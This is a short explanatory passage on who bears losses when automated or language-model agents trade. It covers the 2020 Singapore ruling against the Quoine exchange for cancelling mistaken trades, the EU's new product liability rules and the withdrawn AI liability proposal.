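Operators can be liable for cancelling trades after a fault. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let a trading firm's program sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, although its terms said that completed orders were final, and Singapore's highest court held in 2020 that the exchange had broken its contract. To decide whether the firm had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what the program's author had known and intended. That approach is harder to apply to a language model whose bids nobody wrote or foresaw. An operator that wants to cancel extreme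 trades should therefore publish the price limits and its right to cancel before trading begins.

Claims against the company that made the model are the least certain. The European Union's new product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a bad bargain. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. There is no settled way to divide a loss when an owner's vague instructions, a model's error, a seller's misleading text and an operator's weak checks all contributed. An operator can assign some of these losses in its terms and hold deposits to cover them, but consumer protection law may override terms that leave too much risk with owners.
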